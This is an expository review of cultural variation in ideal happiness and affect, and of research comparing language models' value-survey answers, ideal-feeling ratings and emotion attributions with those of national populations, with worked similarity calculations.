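Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's own life. Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida (2015) drew on ideas common in Japan to develop a different measure, interdependent happiness. It treats happiness as a condition that people share, made up of harmony with others, a quiet mind and a life much like everyone else's. Its nine statements include "You make significant others happy" and "You believe that you and those around you are happy". Someone doing much better than their friends could score high on life satisfaction but low on this scale.

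The *Family First* survey used both scales and asked about a perfect person's family as well as the person. For personal life satisfaction, the German ideal was 2.59 points higher than the Japanese one. For the family's interdependent happiness, the gap was only 1.39 points (7.79 against 6.40), because the Japanese figure was more than a point higher while the German figure hardly changed. Nearly half of the apparent gap in ideal happiness therefore depends on whose happiness the question is about and what kind. The higher Japanese figure is also further evidence that Japanese students were not just choosing the middle of every scale.

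People rated family happiness as more ideal than personal happiness in 48 of the survey's 49 countries, including the United States and Canada. The exception was Ghana, where there was practically no difference. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that Westerners care about themselves and East Asians about their families. The preference for family happiness was small on average (0.2 standard deviations), and national individualism did not predict its size. It was stronger in countries where people have less freedom to leave old relationships and form new ones, although Krys and colleagues had data on this for only 22 countries.

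These differences make international rankings of happiness hard to interpret. *Introduction to a culturally sensitive measure of well-being* (2022) proposes a way to allow for them, because it is hard to justify ranking country A above country B with a measure that reflects only country A's idea of well-being. According to Krys and colleagues, the problem affected policy advice when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told Japan's government to address its students' low life satisfaction. The students had scored above the midpoint of the scale, and the OECD's experts had not considered that the students' ideal level of satisfaction might be lower too.

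### Reasons to distrust happiness

Some people are wary of happiness itself. Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers (2014) reviewed this attitude, which they call aversion to happiness, and Krys and colleagues summarise the four beliefs they found behind it:

- being happy makes misfortune more likely;
- happiness turns people into worse people;
- being happy is bad for the happy person and for others;
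- pursuing happiness is bad for others.

Buddhist teachings treat craving as the source of suffering, and pursuing happiness can be a form of craving. In Islamic thought, happiness may distract people from the right path. In Japan, people who feel happy may worry about troubling others.

A survey could give the same moderate score to two people who hold different beliefs of this kind. A woman who thinks that good luck attracts bad luck may want to be very happy but consider it too risky, and would presumably accept if someone could remove the risk. A guarantee of good fortune would not reassure a Buddhist who thinks that craving is the problem.

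Other people may stop at moderate happiness because they want something else more. Krys and colleagues criticise the common practice of counting meaning, harmony or spirituality only to the extent that they make people happier, and would count each as part of well-being in its own right. On this view, someone who gives up an easy life to care for a parent may be less happy without being worse off. People in happier countries tend to report less meaning in life (a correlation of −.33), which fits the idea that happiness and these other goods do not always rise together.

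Even so, 97% of participants in the newer survey thought it ideal to be at least a little happy, and more than 70% had an ideal above their current level. Diener, Suh and colleagues (1999) reported in *Subjective Well-Being* that the vast majority of students around the world considered happiness extremely important, and that almost all of them ranked it above money. People in all these cultures think someone who is miserable should be happier, but they disagree about whether someone whose life is already going fairly well should want more happiness. About a quarter of participants in the newer survey were below the maximum level of happiness and did not want to be any happier.

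### Whether pursuing happiness helps

The level of happiness people consider ideal could also affect how happy they become. Krys and colleagues found that countries where people consider more happiness ideal tend to have more alcohol use, more bipolar disorder (both correlations were above .40 in the combined data) and somewhat more drug use. After they adjusted for WEIRDness, the links with alcohol and drugs disappeared and the link with bipolar disorder weakened. These are comparisons between countries, so they can't show that the individuals with the highest ideals are the ones who drink more or develop bipolar disorder.

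In *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being* (2015), Brett Ford and colleagues compared individuals' motivation to pursue happiness with their well-being. In the United States, more motivated people had lower well-being. In Germany there was no link, and in Russia and East Asia more motivated people had higher well-being. The researchers attributed the difference to how people pursue happiness, because those in the more collectivist places were more likely to do it through other people, for example by spending time with family and friends.

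The study was correlational, so some of the Americans may have been pursuing happiness because they were already unhappy. East Asians' ideal level of happiness is lower, but the results do not suggest that they would be better off ignoring happiness. The way people pursue happiness may matter more than the level they aim for.

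## Whose survey answers models resemble

Testing models on stated values is practical because the World Values Survey has already collected answers to hundreds of questions about religion, family, politics and morality from large samples in dozens of countries. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and see which country's people answer most like it.

### How researchers compare a model with a country

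The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose survey questions with fixed answers, and find out what share of people in each country gave each answer.
2. Put the questions to the model, usually with an instruction to reply with a number and nothing else. Some researchers also tell it to answer as "an average human being", which leaves the nationality open.
3. Work out how the model's answers are distributed. Researchers can ask the same question many times and count the replies, read off the probability that the model gives each option, or ask the model to state percentages.
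4. Measure how far this distribution is from each country's, and average over all the questions.

For the last step, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used this formula:

similarity = average over questions of (1 − distance between the model's and the country's answers)

Distance here means the Jensen-Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when two answer distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

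Suppose a survey asks whether divorce is justifiable, and the model replies "always" every time. The table compares it with three invented countries.

| | Never (%) | Sometimes (%) | Always (%) | Similarity (Jensen-Shannon) | Similarity (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| Country A | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Country B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Country C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

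For country B, the calculation goes as follows:

- Average the two distributions: 0% never, 25% sometimes, 75% always.
- Measure how far the model is from that average: 1 × log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415.
- Do the same for the country: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208.
- Take the mean of the two results (0.311) and then its square root (0.558).
- Subtract from 1: the similarity is 0.44.

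Because the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, country C gets the same score, even though half of its people gave the answer furthest from the model's. The Wasserstein distance, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses, accounts for order by counting how many steps the answers would have to move. Half of the model's answers would have to move one step to match country B's and two steps to match country C's. Dividing by the longest possible move (two steps) gives distances of 0.25 for country B and 0.50 for country C.

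Country A is the closest by either measure. A real study repeats this for many questions and then ranks the countries.

### The studies that established the finding

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave one of the company's models 2,556 questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers thought this was probably because the model had learned mostly from English text and from feedback given mainly by North Americans. But they were surprised to find that the amount of training on that feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

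The model's answers were also much more concentrated on one option than any population's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. On a question like this, the model's answers differ greatly from every country's, and the similarity ranking mostly depends on how many people in each country chose the model's most likely answer.

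Later that year, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared an OpenAI GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The researchers asked the model each question 1,000 times and compared the answers on 262 variables. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

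Their main result is that the more culturally distant a nation is from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (r = −.70). They measured resemblance by correlating each nation's average answers with the model's answers across all the variables, and took cultural distance from an existing index that was available for 49 of the nations. Cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance.

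Similarity correlated even more strongly with income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (.85 for each). "Rich and developed" is therefore at least as good a description as "Western" of the populations the model resembled.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, carried out the evaluation that placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It uses only ten questions, the ones behind a chart called the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. A statistical procedure condenses the ten answers into scores on the map's two axes, traditional–secular and survival–self-expression. Each country gets a position from its people's average scores, and each model gets one from its own answers. The distance between them is the length of a straight line on the map:

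distance = √((difference on first axis)² + (difference on second axis)²)

GPT-4o was closest to Finland (distance 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands (0.21) and Switzerland (0.28), GPT-3.5 Turbo to Sweden (0.24) and Norway (0.58), and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86) and Iceland (0.97). All four were farthest from Jordan, at distances of 4.10 to 5.14. The United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of them, although it was one of the two nearest in Atari and colleagues' much longer questionnaire.

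The five models consistently leaned towards self-expression, which on this map includes tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. They varied more on the other axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4 Turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. The map is a rough summary, because its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions.

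### Newer models and models from China

Newer models show a similar lean. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same ten questions to five openly available models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, asking them to answer as members of 234 occupations. Some occupations, such as auditors and insurance underwriters, moved the answers towards the Confucian region of the map, but most occupational fields stayed in or near the Western region. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with survey data and found that they best matched those of WEIRD countries.

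All the models in the first three studies were American, so the lean could have come from where the developers worked. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten American models and ten Chinese ones, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Ernie. They used a questionnaire about moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered each question 20 times in every condition.

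Haslett and colleagues compared a model with a person by standardising both sets of ratings and calculating their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match and around 0 when they are unrelated. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Five of the 20 models, two of them Chinese, refused to answer some of these questions, so this comparison excludes them. On the moral questionnaire, the models also resembled Americans more than Chinese people, and the researchers found no sign that the developer's country mattered.

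A few topics account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, and less accepting of hitting children and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from items about caring for others, which the models and the Americans rated especially highly.

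The moral questionnaire is a weaker test of nationality than it looks, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. This shows how much people within China disagree, but it doesn't fully explain the models' results, since every model showed the same tilt much more strongly.

Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes: about half of the text on the web is in English, some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones, and companies everywhere train models to be "harmless", which may bring them closer to American answers about care. They could not test these explanations because developers keep their training data secret.

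Other results for Chinese models are mixed. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared people from the US, Poland and China with small models from the three countries, which were told what kind of person to imitate. None of the models matched its home country best. The worst match between any model and country was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese people (a normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.436).

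*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used statements from debates instead of survey questions, and found that Qwen's answers closely matched Chinese culture on every dimension it measured. DeepSeek's answers did not, and they had the highest score among the models compared for indulgence, which is roughly how freely a culture lets people enjoy themselves. Models from Chinese developers evidently don't always have Chinese values, but it would be too strong to say that they all have American ones.

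### The nearest country can still be far away

Ranking countries by their similarity to a model always puts some country first, even if the model resembles none of them. Atari and colleagues noticed this problem in 2023. The GPT model they tested was closest to WEIRD nations overall, but it was an outlier from every nation on two of the 20 main patterns in the data.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) queried each of 106 models 150,000 times and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. It converted all the answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, which include tradition, achievement and stimulation. Most models were farther from even their closest country than the two most different national populations were from each other, a distance of 0.484.

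About 92% of the squared distance came from a difference in average values, and the rest from differences in how much the answers varied. Models' answers also varied less than people's, and 11 of 21 representative models gave more uniform answers than the most uniform national population. Zhang and colleagues think training to make models stable and helpful produces this narrow, idealised set of values.

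A "WEIRD" model's answers may therefore be more like a Dutch person's than a Jordanian's without being much like either. Tao and colleagues' distances of around 0.2 seem to contradict this, but they are based on ten questions reduced to two scores, and answers with similar scores can still differ in other ways.

### How much the answers depend on the question

A more basic objection is that models may not have stable survey answers to compare. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' average answers, which is about 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

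The same problem appeared in a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models chose between the versions. Their preference on individualism changed significantly when the prompt called the model a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager. Asking the models for reasons first did not significantly change that preference, but it had large effects on their preferences for other values.

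Forced choices can create a bias. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they made the model choose between countries, but it disappeared when they added a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison.

Older models were sensitive to wording as well. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, shows that Google's PaLM answered questions about religion differently depending on whether they asked how "important" or "unimportant" it was. PaLM also didn't look Western on every topic. Its answers about having homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russians and Vietnamese people and farthest from those of the Dutch.

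These results seriously weaken any claim based on a single question or format. Researchers have several replies, some better than others.

Tao and colleagues averaged over ten versions of their prompt and saw no systematic effect of wording. But the versions differed only in how they described the respondent, for example as an "average human being" or a "typical person". The questions, the order of the options and the format stayed the same, and those are closer to what Khan and colleagues varied.

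Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer. They cite earlier work in which such estimates correlated above .96 between original and altered prompts. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus generally placed 40 countries near their most recent survey positions, though the estimates were several years out of date. This is good evidence that current models can estimate how countries differ, but weaker evidence about the opinions a model expresses when the prompt doesn't mention a country.

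Zhang and colleagues accept that models' answers fluctuate, but argue that they do so around a fixed point. A model that wavers between "agree" and "strongly agree", for example, is unstable but still fairly predictable. Their clearest demonstration used a task about predicting emojis rather than values, although their value scores also draw on 625 scenarios.

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou's *Break the Checkbox* confirms that reordering the options changes models' answers. It also finds stronger cultural alignment when models can answer freely instead of picking from a list.

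Agreement between studies is probably the strongest evidence that models' survey answers are not mostly noise. If they were, the countries whose answers they most resemble should vary widely from study to study. Instead, studies using different surveys, models and measures of distance have repeatedly found a better match with rich Western countries than with poorer or more religious ones. A long questionnaire tends to average out random errors on separate questions, but not errors that the questions share. Many of these studies used multiple-choice questions in English, so a tendency such as favouring the first option could affect several of them in the same way.

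Khan and colleagues do not think these evaluations are "fundamentally invalid". The broad lean toward Western answers looks real, but the difference between a model being closest to Finland and to Andorra, for example, is too small to take seriously.

### What the surveys leave out about happiness

One of the ten questions behind the cultural map is about happiness, and none is about excitement or calm. The happiness question is "Taking all things together, rate how happy you would say you are", and its four answers run from "very happy" to "not at all happy", with no neutral option. The other nine questions cover trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national goals and the qualities children should learn.

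Tao and colleagues report where each model landed on the map, but not its answer to the happiness question. That answer would be hard to interpret anyway, because the question asks how happy the respondent is, and the model was answering as an imaginary average person. A reply of "quite happy" could be an estimate of how people generally feel, and it wouldn't show what level of happiness the model treats as ideal.

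The 19 World Values Survey questions that Haslett and colleagues used are all about what can be justified, so none concern happiness. The closest evidence comes from Atari and colleagues, who ran one of their analyses separately on the survey's happiness questions and found a pattern similar to the overall one. This suggests the lean extends to answers about well-being, but the survey's happiness and life-satisfaction questions are about people's actual lives rather than their ideals.

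Zhang and colleagues' stimulation score is the closest measure in these studies to a preference for high arousal. In Schwartz's theory, stimulation means valuing excitement, novelty and challenge. The researchers sorted people into five types. Several well-known models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were closest to the type with the highest stimulation, which makes up about a tenth of people. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were closest to a type with almost none. The score also measures how people want to live rather than how they rate feelings, so it has the same weakness as Gallup's question about a calm or exciting life.

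A model's nearest country on the map probably can't fill these gaps. Khan and colleagues found that one or two cultural dimensions were almost useless for predicting how countries would group on all six dimensions they studied, both in real survey data and in models' answers. If some values predict other values so poorly, they are unlikely to be a good guide to ideal feelings.

For example, the two countries nearest to GPT-4 on the map were Australia and Iceland. In Krys and colleagues' survey, Iceland had one of the highest ideal levels of happiness and Australia one of the lowest, so GPT-4's position on the map is compatible with either a high or a low ideal.

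There is even less evidence about excitement. GPT-4o's survey answers were closest to Finland's, but research on ideal affect hardly covers Europe, so the match doesn't show which feelings the model treats as best.

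## Tests of ideal feelings and emotional expression in models

A model's survey answers reveal little about which feelings it treats as best, so a few research teams have tested this more directly. Some asked models which feelings they would ideally have. Others asked what a person would feel in a given situation, or how strongly that person would show the feeling.

### Which feelings models call ideal

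Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They compared GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, in English and in Chinese, and ran every task 100 times for each combination of model and language. When a task needed pictures, they used the two companies' image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0. Four of their eight tasks dealt with feelings:

- **Pictures.** Draw yourself succeeding at an important goal in the past five years.
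- **Smiles.** Look at two faces, one with a bigger smile, and choose which you would rather be.
- **Ratings.** Say how often you would ideally have each of 39 feelings in a typical week. This task comes from research on Affect Valuation Theory.
- **Descriptions.** Describe your ideal state in your own words.

The table gives the results by system and by language. Dashes mark comparisons for which the paper gives only a significance test.

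| Measure | American system | Chinese system | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited pictures of success | 113 | 79 | – | – |
| Calm pictures of success | 2 | 41 | – | – |
| Chose the bigger smile | 60% | 78% | 73% | 65% |
| Ideal rating, excited feelings (out of 5) | 4.00 | 4.65 | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| Ideal rating, calm feelings (out of 5) | – | – | 4.93 | 4.72 |
| Excited words per description | 0.06 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.44 |
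| Calm words per description | – | – | 2.83 | 1.90 |

The American system scored higher on excitement than the Chinese one only in the pictures. Among pictures of success that showed a clearly excited or calm mood, 98% of the American generator's were excited, compared with 66% of the Chinese generator's.

Pictures of success are weak evidence of ideal feelings, though, because an illustrator has good reason to draw raised arms and a grin to make the success recognisable, whatever the illustrator would like to feel. The American generator also drew energetic distress more often when asked to show failure (25 pictures against 9). This suggests that it draws emotion more intensely in general, much as the American Twitter posts were higher in arousal for both good and bad feelings.

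In the written tasks, calm came out ahead of excitement in both languages, in the descriptions as well as the ratings.

The averages also limit the gap between each model's ratings for calm and excitement. Calm averaged about 4.83 across the two models. ERNIE rated it higher than GPT-4o did but could not go above 5, so GPT-4o's rating must have been at least 4.65. GPT-4o therefore put calm at least 0.65 points above excitement, while ERNIE put it at most 0.35 points above. The larger gap was thus in GPT-4o, the American model, whereas among people it is found in East Asians.

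Hu and colleagues conclude that English prompts make models more emotional in general, because excited and calm ratings both went up, and so did the use of excited and calm words. But the balance between excited and calm also shifted. Excited words made up 35% of the two kinds combined in English and 19% in Chinese, and the gap between the calm and excited ratings was 0.41 in English and 0.60 in Chinese. Both shifts are in the same direction as the difference found in people, so the language of the prompt may have had a small cultural effect that doesn't show in the raw totals.

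### What a perfect score hides

Many of the ratings were near the top of the scale, which is a serious flaw. When Hu and colleagues prompted ERNIE in English, its ratings for calm feelings averaged 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0, meaning it gave every calm feeling the highest possible rating in all 100 runs.

Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. Once calm has reached 5 on a five-point scale, the scale can't show how much more ERNIE favours calm than excitement. The smaller gap in English could be partly an artefact of this limit. The word counts have no such limit, so they are better evidence on this point, although longer answers usually contain more words of every kind.

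Standard deviations can also make the differences between models look too large next to those between people. Hu and colleagues report that the two models' excitement ratings differ by 1.85 standard deviations, compared with a human difference of 0.32. But the models' standard deviation measures how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next, which is much less than people vary from one another. In raw points, the models' ratings differed by 0.65.

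Two further weaknesses affect the whole study. Each task used a single wording, although Khan and colleagues had shown how much wording can change a model's answers. Other models also coded the pictures and counted the emotional words, with no human check on this data. *REGARD* (2026) compares such automated scores with human ones for texts on Russian-language topics and lists the worst disagreements. In one of these, two model judges scored a text about the scientist Lotfi Zadeh at 0.50 for arousal, while people scored it at 0.25. Because the example comes from that list, it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

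### Whether preference training explains the high ratings

Hu and colleagues attribute ERNIE's perfect scores to a "service persona" that they think preference training produces. They think this persona hides whatever cultural differences the model learned from its training text. They present this untested idea as one of their main findings.

The idea is reasonable because people tend to prefer agreeable answers, and a model trained on their preferences could learn to be agreeable about feelings too. It would also explain why ERNIE rated both excitement and calm so highly, when a person who strongly prefers one might care less about the other.

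GPT-4o's results fit less well with the idea of a persona that maximises everything pleasant. GPT-4o is also a preference-trained assistant, but it rated excitement only 4.00 on average and used an excited word in roughly one description out of 17.

There are other possible causes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar tilt towards the positive in ten models, which rated how they would feel about winning or losing money. Gains raised the ratings more than equal losses lowered them, the reverse of the usual human pattern. The paper suggests that the tilt could come from preference training or from human language, since people do not write a neutral record of what they experience. If it comes from human language, a model should show it before preference training. Most of the models did not show the tilt when choosing between gambles, so a model's ratings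 of feelings may not be a good guide to what it will do.

The lack of variation doesn't need a special explanation either, because models often give the same answer every time to questions that have nothing to do with being pleasant. In a later study of emotional expression, several models with an American persona gave the same rating in every run to every pleasant emotion that a person might show after failing a test.

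Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having an open model rate the same 39 feelings before and after preference training, and reporting the ratings for unpleasant feelings too. If the service persona explanation is right, the later version should rate pleasant feelings higher and unpleasant ones lower. If it rates everything higher, the training has mostly changed how it uses the scale. There is better evidence on a separate question, how preference training affects the tone of replies.

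### Which feelings models attribute to people

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, asked models to choose which of 14 emotions a situation would cause. Their benchmark, CEDAR, contains 1,566 situations in each of seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Of these, 1,166 are text only and 400 include a picture.

In one item, you finish urgent work early and secretly play games at your desk while colleagues are busy. Most Japanese speakers said they would feel embarrassed, while speakers of the other six languages said they would feel amused. In another, close female relatives greet one another with kisses on the cheek. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers said they would feel happy, while Chinese and Japanese speakers said they would feel embarrassed.

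At least five native speakers judged each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. The researchers picked the situations because language models predicted different emotions for them in different languages, so the benchmark is deliberately hard. On text, the best of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the correct answer 47% of the time.

To see whether the errors leaned in one direction, Dai and colleagues sorted the emotions into Russell's four quadrants:

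- pleasant and energetic: amusement, happiness, surprise;
- unpleasant and energetic: anger, disgust, fear, pain;
- unpleasant and quiet: embarrassment, sadness;
- pleasant and quiet: awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy.

They then calculated a bias for each quadrant:

bias = (model's choices in the quadrant − native speakers' choices in it) / total number of items × 100

The paper lists how often native speakers chose each emotion and the ratio of GPT-4o's choices to theirs. For example, multiplying the two figures for pleasant, energetic emotions in the text items gives the approximate number of times GPT-4o chose those emotions.

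| Emotion | Native speakers | Ratio | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 902 | 1.85 | 1,669 |
| Surprise | 437 | 1.09 | 476 |
| Amusement | 277 | 2.26 | 626 |
| Total | 1,616 | | 2,771 |

GPT-4o chose one of these emotions 1,155 more times than the native speakers did, a bias of 14.2% across the 8,162 text items in the seven languages.

Dai and colleagues conclude that models systematically favour high-arousal emotions, but differ in which kind they favour. The next table gives the bias in percentage points for three models. The paper reports one figure for each model (14.2 for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3 for InternVL3.5-38B), and the others are estimates calculated from its counts. The last row shows what a model would score if it picked among the 14 emotions at random.

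| | Pleasant, energetic | Unpleasant, energetic | Unpleasant, quiet | Pleasant, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +14 | −2 | −3 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +5 | +11 | −5 | −11 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +6 | +7 | +3 | −18 |
| Random choice | +2 | +14 | −9 | −7 |

Claude's bias is the clearest reason not to interpret these results as a preference for excitement. Compared with native speakers, Claude most overused unpleasant emotions, and it chose anger 2.8 times as often. Mistral Small 3.2 chose anger about five times as often. Choosing anger too often overestimates people's arousal, but it doesn't suggest that the model treats anger as ideal.

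Dai and colleagues single out InternVL, an open model from China, for its mild bias towards unpleasant, quiet emotions. But it is less of an exception than that suggests, because it also chose energetic emotions too often, both pleasant and unpleasant. It chose sadness nearly three times as often as native speakers did. Its shortfall was mostly in relief, which it chose only about a third as often as they did.

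The random row matters because even the best models were wrong more than half the time. Seven of the 14 emotions are energetic, so a model guessing at random would choose an energetic one 50% of the time. Native speakers did so only 34% of the time, which means random guessing would look like a high-arousal bias of 16 percentage points. Random errors could explain a good part of Claude's surplus of unpleasant, energetic emotions, but not GPT-4o's surplus of pleasant ones, which is far larger than guessing would produce.

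But about two-thirds of that surplus is happiness, and it is debatable whether happiness is an energetic emotion. Russell's students placed "happy" close to pure pleasure, with very little energy. If happiness counted as neither energetic nor quiet, GPT-4o's bias towards pleasant, energetic emotions would fall to about 5 points. GPT-4o also chose contentment only 60% as often as native speakers did, so it may often have answered "happiness" where people said "contentment". That would lose some nuance, perhaps important nuance for somebody who wants a quiet life, but it is milder than a preference for excitement.

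### How the bias varies by language

The models' biases were close to zero for English and varied much more for Arabic and Swahili. The most distinctive pattern was in Japanese, where models chose unpleasant, quiet emotions about 20 points too rarely. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 text items, compared with an average of 207 across the seven languages. A model that misses this could congratulate a Japanese user on an award that the user feels embarrassed about.

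Swahili and Hindi speakers in the benchmark chose energetic emotions more often than English speakers did. By the paper's counts, Swahili speakers chose one for 42% of the text items, Hindi speakers for 38%, English speakers for 35% and Japanese speakers for 29%. Speakers of the other three languages did so for 31% or 32%. The situations are unusual, so the figures are weak evidence about daily life in any of these places. But a model that overestimated arousal for every group would be further off for Japanese speakers than for Swahili speakers, and "Western" would not describe that error very well.

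The benchmark also counts only the majority's answer as correct. For about 79% of the text items, enough native speakers gave a different answer for the researchers to record it. When Dai and colleagues retested four of the models and also gave credit for the second most common answer, GPT-4o still scored higher in English than in Japanese (0.76 versus 0.59 out of 1).

### How strongly models say people show emotion

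CEDAR is about what people feel. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, tested what models expect people to show. They used a distinction between two types of emotion:

- **Engaging emotions** connect people or repair their relationships. They include closeness, friendly feelings, guilt and shame.
- **Disengaging emotions** assert a person's individuality. They include pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration.

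Each type includes pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so the distinction is separate from valence. It is also separate from arousal, because someone who passes an exam might show pride in the result or closeness to the friends who helped, and could show either one loudly or quietly.

The human data came from a study by Cristina Salvador and colleagues, *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (2024). Its first part compared 198 European Americans with 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants imagined four situations: doing well in an exam, doing badly in one, hearing good news about friends or family, and hearing bad news about them. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions while discussing it with people close to them.

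Overall, the Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans did the opposite. The Latin Americans were also more expressive in general. Both groups, however, showed more closeness and friendliness than pride and self-esteem, though the difference was larger among Latin Americans. The European Americans were older, averaging 37 years compared with 26 for the Mexicans and 24 for the Chileans, but the researchers found no systematic effect of age.

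A second part of the study added participants from Colombia and Japan. Japanese participants expressed pleasant emotions less than the other groups did, but were more inclined to express guilt and shame. Latin Americans and Japanese people are both usually described as interdependent, meaning they see themselves largely in terms of their relationships. But Latin Americans maintain those relationships by showing warmth, while Japanese people do so partly by showing regret. An assistant that learned a single "non-Western" style would therefore be wrong for at least one of these groups.

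Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the first questionnaire to six models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small GPT model. They told each model to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, in Spanish for the last two. Each model answered the 48 questions 190 times per persona, for a total of 164,160 answers.

All six models had the American persona express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, the reverse of what real European Americans did. In every model except Qwen, the American persona also expressed engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American personas did. These results came mainly from the models' very high ratings for closeness and friendly feelings. The American persona was warmer than the Americans in the study and less inclined to show pride or anger.

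One table in the paper lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, which contradicts the rest of the text and the original study. This looks like a mistake, because the results describe guilt and shame as engaging. The findings for closeness, friendliness, pride and self-esteem would be the same either way.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple Western bias, in which models would portray Americans well and everyone else badly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference training may be responsible here too, since it rewards models for being friendly towards the user. If so, the friendliness trained into the assistant carried over into the character it was playing. They also mention that models may confuse what Americans consider desirable with what Americans express, but they tested neither explanation.

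The questionnaire asked about feeling calm and feeling elated, so the researchers could have directly compared quiet and energetic expression. They left those ratings out of their comparisons, which limits what the study shows about arousal.

### Narrow answers that depend on the question

The models also used much less of the rating scale than people did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of answers:

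effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here *p* is the share of answers at each point on the scale. If every answer is 5, the result is 1. If half are 4 and half are 5, it is 2, and if the answers are spread evenly over all six points, it is 6. For the American persona, the models averaged 2.79 and people averaged 4.94. For the Mexican and Chilean personas, the models averaged 3.30 and 3.23. Both human groups averaged 5.26.

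Some of this difference is expected, because the human figure comes from about 200 people, while the model received the same short description of a person every time. A model that always gave the most typical answer would be a reasonable summary of people's answers, but it would be useless for simulating a population. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (.72 on average) than with the human ratings (.47 on average).

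Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes less likely answers more frequent, hardly changed most models' answers. It made Qwen's answers far more varied, but they matched the human trends less well.

Changing the question had a larger effect. In a second version, the models chose which of two emotions the persona would express more strongly. Gemini now picked the engaging emotion for the American persona 45% of the time, in line with the human result, while the other five still picked it 54% to 69% of the time. The models also chose whether an American or a Latin American would be more expressive. GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi correctly chose the Latin American more than half the time. Mistral and Qwen, which had been right when they rated each emotion separately, chose the American 86% and 98% of the time.

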